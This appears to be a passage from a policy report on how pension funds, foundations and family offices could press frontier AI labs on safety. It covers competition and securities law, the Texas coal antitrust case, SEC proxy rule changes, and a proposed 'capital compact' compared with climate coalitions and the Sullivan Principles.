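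The leading British case is *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022). The trustees of two environmental charities wanted to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, although this ruled out more than half of publicly traded companies. The High Court allowed it. The judge held that trustees can exclude investments they reasonably believe conflict with their charity's purposes, but that they have to weigh the seriousness of the conflict against the likely financial loss. They should be careful about decisions made on purely moral grounds, because a charity's supporters may hold different views.

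A British charity that works to prevent pandemics could therefore exclude from its investments a lab that released models without testing whether they help people make biological weapons. A charity whose purpose is unrelated to AI risk would have trouble finding a similar conflict. The ruling concerns how a charity invests its own money, and an agreement between several charities to exclude the same lab would also have to comply with competition law.

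### The coal case

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Clayton Act prohibits buying or using a company's shares where this may substantially reduce competition. It exempts people who buy shares solely as an investment, so long as they don't use the shares to reduce competition.

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard under both laws, and two more states joined later. The three managers together owned roughly 25% to 34% of each of seven coal companies and smaller stakes in two others. The states accuse the managers of using climate groups, votes and meetings to make the companies produce less coal. Between 2019 and 2022, the companies' output of thermal coal, the kind burned in power stations, fell by 19.2% while its price rose by 25.5%.

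In August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the states' case against the managers proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage, he had to assume that the states' allegations were true. The states had no direct evidence that the managers had made an agreement. He wrote that the managers made a promise to the public by joining a climate group, but not necessarily to each other.

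A court can also infer an agreement from similar behaviour if there are other signs of coordination. BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the same climate group on the same day, which Kernodle counted as one such sign. He also counted the managers' shared moral motive, their financial interest in higher coal prices and their requests for information about future production. He called the question "a close call".

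Competition law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing agreements, as automatically illegal. Kernodle decided that this rule did not apply to investors who pressure companies in another industry, so the states will have to prove that the managers harmed competition. He also held that even a passive investor loses the Clayton Act's exemption if it uses its votes to reduce competition.

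The managers deny coordinating their decisions or telling any company to produce less, according to Claims Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). They say coal output rose during the period, which is true if the count starts in 2020, when Covid had cut demand. The legal scholars Hanawalt and Fitch (2026), in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, raise other difficulties with applying competition law to climate alliances, including how to show that a measure against climate change amounts to a restriction on output and how to define the market while the economy is moving to cleaner energy.

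The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which enforce federal competition law, support the states. They mainly argue that investors who own several competitors should not be able to make them all produce less, whatever their reasons, because customers will pay more. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also called the case part of a fight against "left-wing ideologues". His remark makes it easier for critics to describe the case as political, but describing it that way doesn't rebut the argument about prices.

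In 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority added to the pressure on investors by accusing them of forming a "climate cartel". It sent questions to more than 130 companies and pension funds about their membership of Climate Action 100+, an investor group. The committee's Democrats found no evidence that anyone had broken competition law. Answering such an inquiry can take a small pension fund's staff weeks, even though the inquiry cannot make joint action illegal.

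Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. BlackRock and State Street have since narrowed the case, but claims that Iowa and Nebraska brought for their electricity consumers survived (Jarvis, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, 2 November 2026). On 3 November, a Democrat won the election for Texas attorney general, the office that leads the lawsuit (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). He could withdraw Texas, but the other states could continue the case.

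### Applying the rules to AI

Suppose fifty pension funds pay for a study of how frontier labs test their models, and each then votes as it likes. This is almost certainly lawful, because none of them has promised to do anything. They should be more careful with information that labs could use to coordinate, such as release dates, prices or plans for computing capacity. A fund that learned one lab's plans in a private meeting shouldn't pass them to that lab's rivals.

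The funds could also ask every lab to publish the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. This would be an agreement among the funds, but it would be hard to show that publishing safety results reduces competition. The FTC and the Justice Department told the Texas court that investors may still confer with directors about good governance and oversight. Most requests for disclosure about AI would fit that description.

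Asking labs to publish their future plans is riskier. Kernodle allowed a separate claim that the managers' requests for climate data would let coal companies work out each other's future production. If all the labs announced when they would train their next models and with how much computing power, they could slow down together and raise prices. People worried about a race between labs would want this information. The funds could reduce the legal risk by asking labs to give their plans to a regulator or an independent auditor instead.

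An agreement among fifty funds to refuse capital to any lab that will not slow down would carry the greatest legal risk. If signed, it would be the kind of direct evidence that the states lacked in the coal case, and its stated purpose would be to delay products. Kernodle wrote that good intentions do not excuse a breach of competition law, and he counted the managers' shared moral purpose as evidence against them. A universal owner also has reason to want the same limits on every lab, which would make the agreement look more like a restriction on a whole industry.

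The funds' best legal defence might be that they are too small to affect the labs. Fifty funds that each hold 0.1% of the market would together own 5% of each company, and a lab could raise that money from other investors. But an agreement too weak to affect the labs would not slow AI down either.

Two disputes about advertising point in different directions. In the first, X, Elon Musk's social media company, accused advertisers of organising an illegal boycott. A judge in Dallas dismissed the case in March 2026 because X had not shown the kind of harm that competition law covers (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). In a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented one of the advertisers, the judge said X was complaining that its customers had together chosen its competitors. Investors who chose one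 AI lab over another could make a similar argument in their defence.

Three weeks later, however, the FTC accused three large advertising agencies of colluding by using a shared standard to avoid certain websites. The agencies accepted ten-year orders that forbid such agreements, according to Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*. *Last 'Big 6' Advertiser Settles FTC Group Boycott Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reported that all six of the biggest agencies had settled with the FTC by the end of June. Because they settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right.

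The FTC's theory was that advertising agencies should compete for clients by offering better standards. That theory would fit asset managers better than pension funds, because managers compete for pension funds' business, while pension fund members usually can't choose another fund. If several managers adopted one standard for excluding labs, they would be much like the advertising agencies, whereas pension funds that did the same would be more like X's advertisers.

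Foundations might have a further defence, because the Supreme Court has protected some boycotts as political expression, including a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). But in 1990 it ruled against lawyers who refused to represent poor defendants until the government raised their pay, because the lawyers stood to gain financially. A foundation with no AI shares would be closer to the civil rights campaigners, while one with a large stake in a rival lab would have a much weaker case.

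British competition law is less strict about investors acting together, at least on environmental issues. Under official guidance from 2023, agreements between shareholders to support a company's environmental policies are unlikely to raise competition concerns. The guidance does not cover AI safety, though the regulator could issue similar guidance on it.

### When shareholders become a group

American securities law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report it. Shareholders who act together as a group must add up their holdings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, clarified in 2023 guidance that most ordinary cooperation does not create a group.

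| What shareholders do | Does it make them a group? |
|---|---|
| Exchange views about a company | No, if they agree on nothing further |
| Meet its directors together | No, if they agree on nothing further |
| File a non-binding proposal together | No, not by itself |
| Announce separately how each will vote | No |
| Agree to vote together to replace directors | Generally yes |

The fifty funds would own exactly 5% of each company, so a fifty-first could take them past the threshold if they had agreed to vote together. Even then, the law would require them to file a report and would not ban the agreement. In Britain, investors who vote together do not normally come under the takeover rules unless they are trying to gain control of the board.

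In February 2025, SEC staff issued guidance that made it harder for the biggest asset managers to press companies for change. Investors with more than 5% of a company can file a short report, Schedule 13G, if they are not trying to influence control of the company. Otherwise they must file the more detailed Schedule 13D. An investor may now lose the right to file Schedule 13G if it presses a company to change a policy, for instance by threatening to vote against directors who refuse. It can still explain its views and how they affect its votes. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance.

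A manager with 7% of Alphabet can therefore say it would like clearer board oversight of AI. If it adds that it will oppose the chair unless Alphabet complies, it may have to file the longer report for that stake. Pension funds rarely have this problem because their stakes are usually too small. Five per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost $75 billion, well over Railpen's total assets, so Railpen could cross the threshold there only as part of a group. Railpen is more cautious about voting against American directors than the 5% rule requires.

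### Shareholder proposals after the SEC stepped back

The SEC's rule on shareholder proposals lets an investor with as little as $2,000 of a company's shares put a request on the ballot if it has held them for three years. Investors can file together, but since 2020 they have not been allowed to combine their holdings to reach the minimum. Companies may exclude some proposals, and until 2025 they usually asked SEC staff to confirm that they had grounds to do so.

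In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped judging most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the 2026 season, citing a backlog after the government shutdown and the amount of guidance already available. A company only had to tell the SEC that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, and the staff would reply that they did not object. Many investors feared that companies would exclude far more proposals.

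Companies tried to exclude 26% of shareholder proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 42% a year earlier, according to *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026). The share of proposals that went to a vote rose from 60% to 64%. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have made many companies cautious about excluding proposals. Investors filed about a fifth fewer proposals overall, but the number on AI rose from 18 to 24 by the review's count. Companies left only four of those 24 off the ballot.

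Investors whose proposals are excluded now have to persuade the company or go to court. They filed six lawsuits in 2026. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, cited this low number to defend the change and called the old process "tedious, and evidently ineffectual". The number could equally be low because few investors could afford to sue. A lawsuit could cost a small church pension plan more than its shares are worth, whereas an opinion from SEC staff used to be free.

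Atkins has suggested that state law may not give shareholders a right to propose non-binding resolutions. If so, companies could exclude nearly every AI proposal. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that no company had yet tested the idea. SEC staff are writing a new rule on shareholder proposals, but it is unlikely to be in force for the 2027 meetings. Another commissioner, Hester Peirce, wants to require shareholders who file proposals to hold a meaningful financial stake, so that companies don't spend other shareholders' money answering proposals that have little to do with the value of the business.

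Texas already lets listed companies based and incorporated there require an investor to own 3% of the shares, or $1 million worth, before filing a shareholder proposal. SpaceX, which owns the frontier lab xAI, is a Texas company. A pension fund might well own $1 million of its shares, but most small foundations and church groups, which file many of the proposals, would not.

### Pressure on proxy advisers

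President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against what it called politically motivated proxy advisers. The order directed the SEC to review its rules on them and to consider whether investors who follow the same adviser could count as a group. If the SEC decided they could, thousands of funds might have to check their combined holdings against the 5% threshold just because they bought the same research.

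The Department of Labor followed in April 2026 with guidance that proxy advisers often owe ERISA plans the same duties as trustees. When they do, they must advise plans to vote only for the best risk-adjusted return, not to promote a public policy, according to Mondaq's *DOL Issues New Guidance Targeting Retirement Plan Proxy Voting*. The department also said that ERISA does not override state laws requiring advisers to disclose when their advice has a purpose other than financial return, according to National Law Review's *New DOL Guidance Raises Legal Risk of ESG Investments*. An adviser could still recommend a vote for better AI oversight, but it would need to explain how the vote helps the plan financially.

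If the restrictions weaken advisory firms, more decisions could fall to the largest managers or to company boards, because a small fund with shares in 3,000 companies can't research every ballot. Defenders of the restrictions say that two advisory firms have too much power over company votes. They also argue, fairly, that managers who automatically follow the firms' advice are not doing their job.

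### Why fear goes further than the law

None of these laws bans a pension fund from considering AI risk or asking a lab about it. Much of the caution comes from the cost of being sued. American Airlines paid no damages but still owes $4.6 million in fees, and a smaller employer might decide not to risk a similar bill over a vote on AI.

Vanguard settled an antitrust suit brought by 13 states for $29.5 million, a small sum for a firm that manages more than $10 trillion, but it also accepted five years of restrictions that no court had ordered. It must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment and stay out of groups that push for specific output or emissions targets, and it may not threaten to sell shares to make a company act, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that it also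 can't nominate directors or file shareholder proposals. Those two restrictions apply to AI companies as well as coal companies, so a pension fund that wants to put pressure on an AI lab can't get Vanguard's help with either.

The settlement may also give some pension funds more say. Vanguard agreed to let investors choose a voting policy in funds that together hold at least half of the assets in its American share funds. A pension fund in one of these funds could choose a policy that supports stronger oversight of AI, even though Vanguard itself has promised to stay passive.

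## What makes joint action difficult in practice?

Much of what investors might want to do together about AI is lawful, but many of them lack the votes, staff or information to do it well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) draws on 60 interviews and on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Researchers asked the investors which real-world aims and specific actions investors could pursue, and what would help. The roundtables are part of a research programme that also studies how AI could cause parts of the financial system to fail, according to the initiative's *Autumn Newsletter* (2025).

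Most attendees worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed shares. They are well placed to describe a meeting with Alphabet, but probably know less about negotiating with a venture fund. They had also chosen to spend time on AI governance, so their views aren't evidence of what trustees who have never discussed the subject think.

Investors have been organising on climate change for much longer than on AI risk. *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change?* (Gosling, Hirt and Gimenes, 2026) describes how that has gone, based on five workshops in late 2025 with more than 60 asset owners and managers, who between them had $40 trillion to $50 trillion. Participants said that investors have overestimated their own influence. This is more credible because it comes from a sympathetic group. Most participants were heads of responsible investment, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning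 charity, helped to pay for the project.

### Managers who see things differently

The asset owners at the climate workshops often described climate change as a danger to the whole economy over decades, while the managers looked mainly at single companies over a few years. Managers complained that owners asked for climate work but left it out of contracts, then judged managers on short-term returns. A pension fund would repeat this mistake if it wrote to its manager about frontier AI and then dismissed the manager for one bad year.

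Trustees who want a manager that shares their concerns have little information to help them choose one. Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest American asset managers mentioned AI in its voting policy, so trustees would have to study the managers' past votes, which vary widely.

Choosing a voting policy within a manager's fund solves only part of the problem, because the manager still handles discussions with companies. A pension fund's shares might count towards a vote for better AI oversight while the manager's staff tell the company that they are satisfied. IPE reported that an earlier review of votes at oil and gas companies also found a gap between what owners expected and what managers did, and that some managers thought they had to choose between voting and engagement.

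Owners can drop a manager whose stewardship they find inadequate. BlackRock lost a €5 billion Dutch mandate over climate in 2025, though Gosling and colleagues say that stewardship rarely decides who gets hired. According to IPE, data that PRI members reported for 2025 suggest that owners are now building responsible investment into contracts and the choice of managers. The data are self-reported and cover responsible investment in general, but a fund that already has such contract terms could add a paragraph on AI fairly easily.

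### Small teams and a technical subject

For everyday risks such as biased hiring software, a stewardship team has too many companies to cover. If answering Railpen's 18 questions took an analyst two days per company (an invented figure), a fund with 3,000 holdings would keep that analyst busy for about 27 years. The team has to choose which companies to examine, and Caroline Escott, Railpen's head of stewardship, says in an interview that finding where AI matters most financially is itself a challenge (Giblin, 2025, *How can investors best oversee AI-related risk?*). Abrams, who leads the PRI's work on human rights, social issues and governance, says many investors are unsure where to begin.

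Catastrophic risk involves far fewer companies but much harder questions. If a lab reports that its new model gave volunteers little help in planning a biological attack, an investor would want to know how many volunteers took part, what they already knew, how hard the testers tried to get around the model's safeguards, and whether they tested the version that the lab released. A corporate governance specialist could learn to ask these questions in an afternoon, but few pension funds are likely to employ anyone with the expertise to judge the answers.

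Funds could share an expert cheaply. If fifty funds split the cost of a specialist at $300,000 a year, each would pay $6,000. The Investor AI Resource Hub, a non-profit platform, already helps investors draw on the knowledge of AI governance charities. Its director started it as part of his work for Omidyar Network, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Laurie Fitzjohn-Sykes* profile.

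Money is only part of the problem, since many funds that call climate change a serious danger still assign few staff to it. Gosling and colleagues take this as a sign of a disconnect inside the institutions. IPE reported that 20 senior figures from pension funds, insurers and endowments, brought together by the PRI, want chief investment officers to speak up on environmental, social and governance topics instead of leaving them to specialist teams. A lab would probably give more attention to a safety question if it came from the person who decides whether to buy its shares.

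Gao proposes in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) help stewardship resourcing?* that asset owners use AI to fill the growing gap in stewardship resources. AI could help them read 3,000 annual reports, but relying on a lab's own model to assess that lab's safety claims would be unwise.

### Figures that don't match

Trustees who want to know whether a company's oversight of AI is unusual will get different answers from different sources. The AI Company Data Initiative put board or committee oversight at 40% worldwide. According to Abrams, ISS examined more than 3,000 US-listed companies and found that only about 8% disclosed any board oversight. The two studies used different samples and probably different definitions.

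Asking companies directly doesn't necessarily produce better information. Fidelity's *Governing in the age of AI* reports that, in a survey of 31 Australian companies, more than 40% expected AI to have little effect on their workforce over the next one to two years or said it was too early to tell. Fidelity suspects that some played down the subject after a public backlash against AI-related redundancies. If so, campaigns about jobs could make companies even more guarded.

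### Many initiatives, few backers

In a single blog post, Abrams points newcomers to five sets of guidance, five investors' published approaches and three outside initiatives, and mentions the PRI's own working group. A small team could spend all the time it had set aside for AI just reading this material.

Omidyar Network has organized or supported much of the activity. Besides supporting the resource hub, it helped convene a June 2025 summit for pension funds, endowments and other investors representing over $4.4 trillion, according to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Responsible Data and AI Investment in Private Markets LP Summit*. In January 2026 it co-hosted an online event about the findings of a series of investor roundtables and "new efforts" to bring companies and investors together (Omidyar Network and Partnership on AI's *Building Trust in AI*). The hub's director is also a research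 affiliate of the Oxford initiative.

When the same people work on several projects, they can avoid duplication more easily. But groups that appear separate may be consulting the same few dozen interested investors, and several of these groups would suffer if Omidyar Network turned to other causes.

Investors have already faced these difficulties in climate coalitions. Workshop participants credited Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on climate, with getting climate change onto the agenda of almost every large company's board within a few years. But they were also tired of coalitions multiplying and widening their aims. A few investors did most of the work while others benefited without contributing, and asset owners tended to endorse coalitions while their managers supplied the staff time.

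### Which risk comes first?

How investors rank AI risks depends on whose losses they count. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) adds "impact materiality", meaning effects on society and the environment, to the familiar categories of risk to one holding and risk to the whole system. One event can be material in more than one way. In May 2025, Abrams writes, an American court let job applicants over 40 bring a nationwide collective action against the software company Workday, alleging that its AI screening put them at a disadvantage. Workday's shareholders could end up paying for the alleged harm to the applicants.

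A catastrophe would be material in all three ways, but an investor can't point to a lawsuit or a past loss as proof. Boards also tend to deal first with whatever their regulator has asked about, so a small British pension scheme that has tested its portfolio for an AI downturn may have no time left for anything else.

Investors with different priorities want different things from the same company. If a lab could delay a model by six months to finish its safety tests, a fund worried about catastrophe would want the delay. A fund that doubted AI companies would ever earn back their spending might oppose it, because the revenue would arrive later. The delay would make little difference to a fund concerned about energy use if the data centres kept running. Human rights investors and safety investors can also clash, since a lab that monitors its users closely is more likely to catch someone designing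 a virus but intrudes on everyone else's privacy.

Investors eager for returns can set all of these concerns aside. Charles Radclyffe of the data company EthicsGrade argued in January 2025 that generative AI had dampened investors' worries, and that they were far more likely to press companies to adopt AI than to govern it (ESG Investor, *Governance Concerns Outstripped by AI Ambition*). The voting policies and campaigns since then suggest he was too pessimistic about pension funds, though perhaps not about investors in general.

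In a more recent poll, at the PRI's 20th anniversary event in London, 66% of respondents thought AI risk had at least as much downside potential as climate risk over the next five years, according to Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams of the PRI. People who attend such an event are more worried than most investors. The question also covered all AI risks together, so someone who feared a stock market crash and someone who feared an engineered virus could have given the same answer.

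### What a broad request leaves out

A coalition can avoid arguments about priorities by asking for something that suits all its members. Sodali found that investors were converging on four requests: a board with the skills to oversee AI, a formal policy, a place for AI in the company's strategy and risk management, and disclosure that links the other three. According to the consultancy EY, investors also want to know which committee is responsible for AI, who briefs the board on it and how often.

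A group could start with specific requests and end up with vague ones as its members ask for changes. Suppose three funds draft a letter asking labs to publish their tests for dangerous capabilities, name the person who can stop a release, and state which test result would make them stop it. One fund's lawyer is nervous about the last request, so they drop it. A fund with no technical staff prefers to ask for "information on AI risk management" instead of test results. Another wants to send the letter to banks and retailers too, which don't release models, so the request for a named person becomes one for "board-level responsibility for AI". Forty funds sign the final letter. Alphabet can truthfully reply that its board oversees AI and that it has a risk committee, but the funds still don't know what would stop a release.

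The usual reply is that investors have to start somewhere. In an episode of PRI's *The Responsibility of Investing* podcast, the speakers acknowledged that there was no perfect framework but urged investors to begin anyway and build their skills over time. They argued that even basic questions show a company that its shareholders care. This argument has some merit. A fund that has never asked Alphabet who oversees AI is unlikely to begin by asking about the design of a bioweapons test, and it will find it easier to ask about a dangerous model once it has a contact at the company.

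Climate Action 100+ built capacity in this way, by improving disclosure and expertise. But many workshop participants felt that large coalitions became less effective when they moved on to specific requests about cutting emissions, because their members' interests were hard to align. Investors' efforts had not materially changed the path of emissions. A broad AI coalition could likewise spend years preparing for a request that its members never agree on.

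Joint action may not have years to develop. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). They asked for much more than the companies' shareholders have.

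A small group with one narrow request and an end date might do better. Participants in the climate workshops were strongly interested in such groups, for example on methane, where a company can often do a lot of good at little cost. On AI, a handful of funds could ask labs only which test result would stop a release, while still belonging to a broader coalition. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the pace of frontier AI, suggests that labs publish a "governance map" and a register of decisions. These would describe how a lab is run, not what its models can do, so they would reveal less to competitors and be closer to what stewardship teams already understand.

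### Would lobbying suit investors better?

Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams report that investors were largely absent from the stage at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day event in Geneva in 2026. They think investors are missing a chance to shape rules while many governments are still looking for models to follow. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

Investors have had some contact with policymakers elsewhere. Project Liberty Institute says that it, Omidyar Network and the private markets investor EQT spoke at the OECD when the organisation was considering how to turn its AI principles into guidance for investors. The Universal Owners Council's *Response to Consultation* advised the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, to consider more system-level risks. But that consultation covered how banks and other financial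 firms adopt AI, not how labs develop it.

The OECD uses the term "macro stewardship" for investors' efforts to persuade governments to correct market failures. For catastrophic risk, this has clear advantages over approaching companies one at a time. A law can bind rival labs at the same time, including OpenAI, whose shares the public can't buy, and Alphabet and Anthropic, where ordinary shareholders have little say. American competition law also generally protects groups that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would restrict a market.

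Gosling and colleagues similarly concluded that investors in climate action can't keep forcing companies to act against their commercial interests, and that government policy has to change those interests. The parallel is imperfect because cutting emissions requires changes at thousands of companies, while only a handful build frontier models. But competition between these labs still limits how far any one will slow down to please its shareholders.

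However, few investors lobby on climate policy. The workshop participants gave five reasons: they lacked the skills, doubted that it was their place, feared political retaliation, had no suitable industry body to work through, and belonged to financial groups with conflicting interests. All five could apply to AI. For instance, a bank may manage pension money in one department and earn fees from an AI company's share offering in another.

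The report sorts climate lobbying into three levels, which the table below extends to AI with illustrative examples.

| Level | Climate example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on disclosure and financial products | Climate reporting | Standard reporting of serious AI incidents |
| Policy that makes certain investments workable | Support for offshore wind | Liability rules that let insurers cover AI agents |
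| Policy for the whole economy | A carbon price | Compulsory safety tests, or limits on the pace of development |

Most investors are comfortable only at the first level, and even there their support for American climate disclosure rules faded after the change of administration. The rules that matter most for catastrophic risk are at the third level, where investors' expertise and right to speak are easiest to challenge. Lobbying is therefore the better tool for this risk in principle, but investors are least willing to lobby for third-level rules.

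Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams suggest that investors supply governments with evidence of how AI risks become financially material. This would work well for lawsuits or cyberattacks but do little for a catastrophe, because the losses would appear only after it was too late to prevent them. Pension funds could be more useful by telling legislators that, as owners of the labs, they would accept the cost of compulsory safety tests. A company that had opposed the tests on its shareholders' behalf would find this hard to answer.

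Many people are now urging investors to help shape AI policy, but examples of investors lobbying for rules on frontier labs are much harder to find. *Sparking Good Governance* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that Railpen's framework calls for investors to advocate responsible AI policy. Altiorem's *AI in your portfolio* says a paper from the Intentional Endowments Network encourages endowments to respond to consultations. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reports that Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network has made a similar appeal to impact investors.

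### Could the three kinds of owner help one another?

Pension funds have the most shareholder votes and can speak for millions of savers, but they must show that their actions serve their members' interests, and they often answer to politicians too. Foundations are free to fund research that will never earn a return, though most have few shares to vote. A family office can decide quickly and buy directly into a private company, but outsiders can't hold it to its promises and may not know about them.

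In theory these strengths complement each other. A foundation could pay researchers to compare how labs decide whether to release a model. Pension funds could take the results to Alphabet's board and to legislators, and a family with a stake in OpenAI could raise them privately with the company.

Foundations and pension funds have begun to work together in roughly this way, through the summit and the resource hub that Omidyar Network supported. The arrangement has political drawbacks. Some participants in the climate workshops thought it a weakness that investors' lobbying was done by a foundation-funded charity rather than a recognised industry association. A public pension fund in a conservative American state would find it awkward to cite research funded by the Ford Foundation. Tax rules also limit foundations' funding of lobbying, so pension funds would have to pay for that themselves,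 which asset owners have been reluctant to do on climate.

Family offices are harder to include because a family with a large stake in an AI lab could stop asking about safety to protect its investment, and its partners might not notice. The partners would be unwise to depend on such a family for anything essential, though it could still provide introductions and early information about private companies.

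Pension funds could make foundation money less of a liability by paying part of the cost of joint research and choosing the researchers themselves. Fifty funds paying $6,000 a year each could employ the shared specialist without foundation money.

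## Could asset owners make their capital conditional on AI safety?

A shared specialist could tell fifty pension funds whether a lab's safety tests are any good, but the lab could still ignore the funds. In *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?*, the financier Alex Friedman (2026) proposes a "capital compact", in which large asset owners would refuse money to AI companies that fall short of agreed safety standards, to give the companies a stronger reason to listen. Unlike the campaigns and coalitions that pension funds have joined so far, the compact is explicitly about existential risk.

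### How the compact would work

Friedman starts from the universal-owner argument: sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and large endowments lose from a disaster anywhere, even when taking risks with AI pays off for a single company or government. He puts their combined assets at more than $75 trillion and proposes these steps:

1. A founding group of sovereign funds, public pension funds and foundation endowments agrees to treat existential risk as a binding part of how it governs its investments.
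2. The members choose common measures, such as whether a company has independent safety audits and whether people oversee AI systems that take part in critical decisions.
3. Every asset manager that handles members' money reports on these measures.
4. Each member adds up the results for its whole portfolio and sends them to a neutral non-profit that the members set up.
5. The non-profit removes the names, pools the data and publishes benchmarks. Members publish their own results for comparison, with independent verification above certain thresholds.
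6. Companies in high-risk fields undergo independent safety audits and show that they follow established risk-management rules. Otherwise they get no capital from members.

Only the last step withholds money, and Friedman says the least about it. He doesn't say what would count as a pass, who would choose the auditors, or whether members would have to sell shares they already own.

Friedman has a business interest in this kind of reporting. He co-founded Novata, according to the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*. Novata sells software that private-market investors use to collect and compare sustainability data, and its early backers included the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network. If every manager working for the compact had to report on AI safety, firms like Novata would have more to sell. This may explain why the plan has so much detail on data,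 though it doesn't make the idea wrong. No asset owner appears to have adopted the plan since May, and published replies to it are hard to find.

### South Africa and the carbon questionnaire

Friedman cites two earlier cases where he says enough investors joined to change a whole market. One is the Sullivan Principles of 1977, in which Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, asked American companies in South Africa to desegregate their workplaces, pay black and white staff equally for equal work, and train and promote more black employees. Many American universities and pension funds then refused to hold shares in companies that had not signed. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the signatories every year.

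This is the closest precedent for the compact, because investors attached a condition to their money and an outside firm checked whether companies met it. Many of the signatories' workplaces improved. But American companies employed only a tiny share of South Africa's workers, and the apartheid laws stayed in force. In 1987 Sullivan renounced his principles and called on companies to leave the country. Similarly, an AI lab could pass every audit while the race between labs continued.

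The other case is the Carbon Disclosure Project, which began in the early 2000s when 35 investors asked the world's largest companies to report their emissions. Thousands of companies now do so, and the project is good evidence that pooled requests can produce comparable data. Investors had little reason to leave the group, because it asked them only to put their names to a questionnaire. They never promised to withhold capital from companies that didn't answer, so the project provides no evidence about the compact's last step.

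### What happened to the climate coalitions

Since 2017, Climate Action 100+ has asked the companies with the highest emissions for board oversight of climate risk, emissions cuts in line with the Paris Agreement, and better disclosure. In 2023 it began a new phase that put more weight on carrying out the cuts. JPMorgan's asset management arm and State Street left in February 2024, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. State Street said the new phase conflicted with its independence in voting and in talks with companies, while JPMorgan said it now had enough staff of its own. All three were also under pressure from Republican politicians.

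The coalition did best when it asked oil and gas companies to cut leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. This was a narrow request that companies could meet at fairly low cost and without changing their strategy, and satellite data can show whether they have done it. Some of the larger producers made commitments after investors pressed them, and Gosling and colleagues say investors' lobbying helped bring about stricter methane rules in the United States and Europe. Requests to produce less oil or switch to renewable energy largely failed.

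Friedman dismisses two other climate groups, the Net Zero Asset Owner Alliance and the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, as failures whose pledges seemed to come at the expense of returns. He is about half right. The Glasgow alliance brought together separate groups of banks, managers and owners that promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Its banking group closed in October 2025 after the biggest American banks left. BlackRock quit the managers' group in January 2025, saying that membership had caused confusion and brought legal inquiries. The managers' group then suspended its work and later resumed it under a looser commitment.

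The asset owners' group has survived, though it has lost some members, including the insurer Munich Re, which complained of complex and legally uncertain climate rules. Gosling and colleagues note that the group recently reaffirmed its goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. This is mildly encouraging for a compact of asset owners, who don't have to please clients with opposing views. But a group can stay together without achieving much. At the end of 2024, 127 investors had published targets under the alliance's framework or a similar one, and only five of them mentioned trying to influence public policy, which Gosling and colleagues consider the main determinant of emissions.

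In 2025 three British institutions, People's Pension, Brunel Pension Partnership and Scottish Widows, tried putting pressure on asset managers instead. Their joint statement sets out what the signatories expect from managers on climate in voting, staffing and talks with companies. By April 2026 it had 35 signatories with over $2 trillion, according to People's Pension's *System change*. In a separate statement, Brunel Pension Partnership's *Asset Owner Statement on Net Zero Asset Managers (NZAM)*, 53 signatories with $3.7 trillion urge managers to join NZAM or stay in it. They include Railpen and one British grant-making foundation.

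Neither statement threatens to dismiss a manager, and neither page reports that a manager has changed its conduct. People's Pension did move about £28 billion away from State Street on its own in early 2025, over differences on stewardship. That was less than 1% of the money State Street managed, but a manager depends on client fees, so it has more reason than an AI lab to worry about losing a pension fund.

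No American public pension fund signed either statement. The October 2025 briefing paper for the LSE workshops, also by Gosling and colleagues, says climate coalitions are becoming more European as American investors leave. If an AI compact had the same membership, investors based mostly in London, Paris and Stockholm would be asking American labs to meet their conditions.

### What a boycott costs a company

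Research on South Africa suggests that shareholder boycotts have little effect on share prices. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) looked for unusual price movements when legislators or shareholders pressed companies to leave South Africa, and when companies announced they were leaving. It found little discernible effect on the companies, on banks with South African business or on South Africa's markets. One reason was that South Africa made up so little of the companies' business. That reason doesn't apply to a lab, whose whole business is AI.

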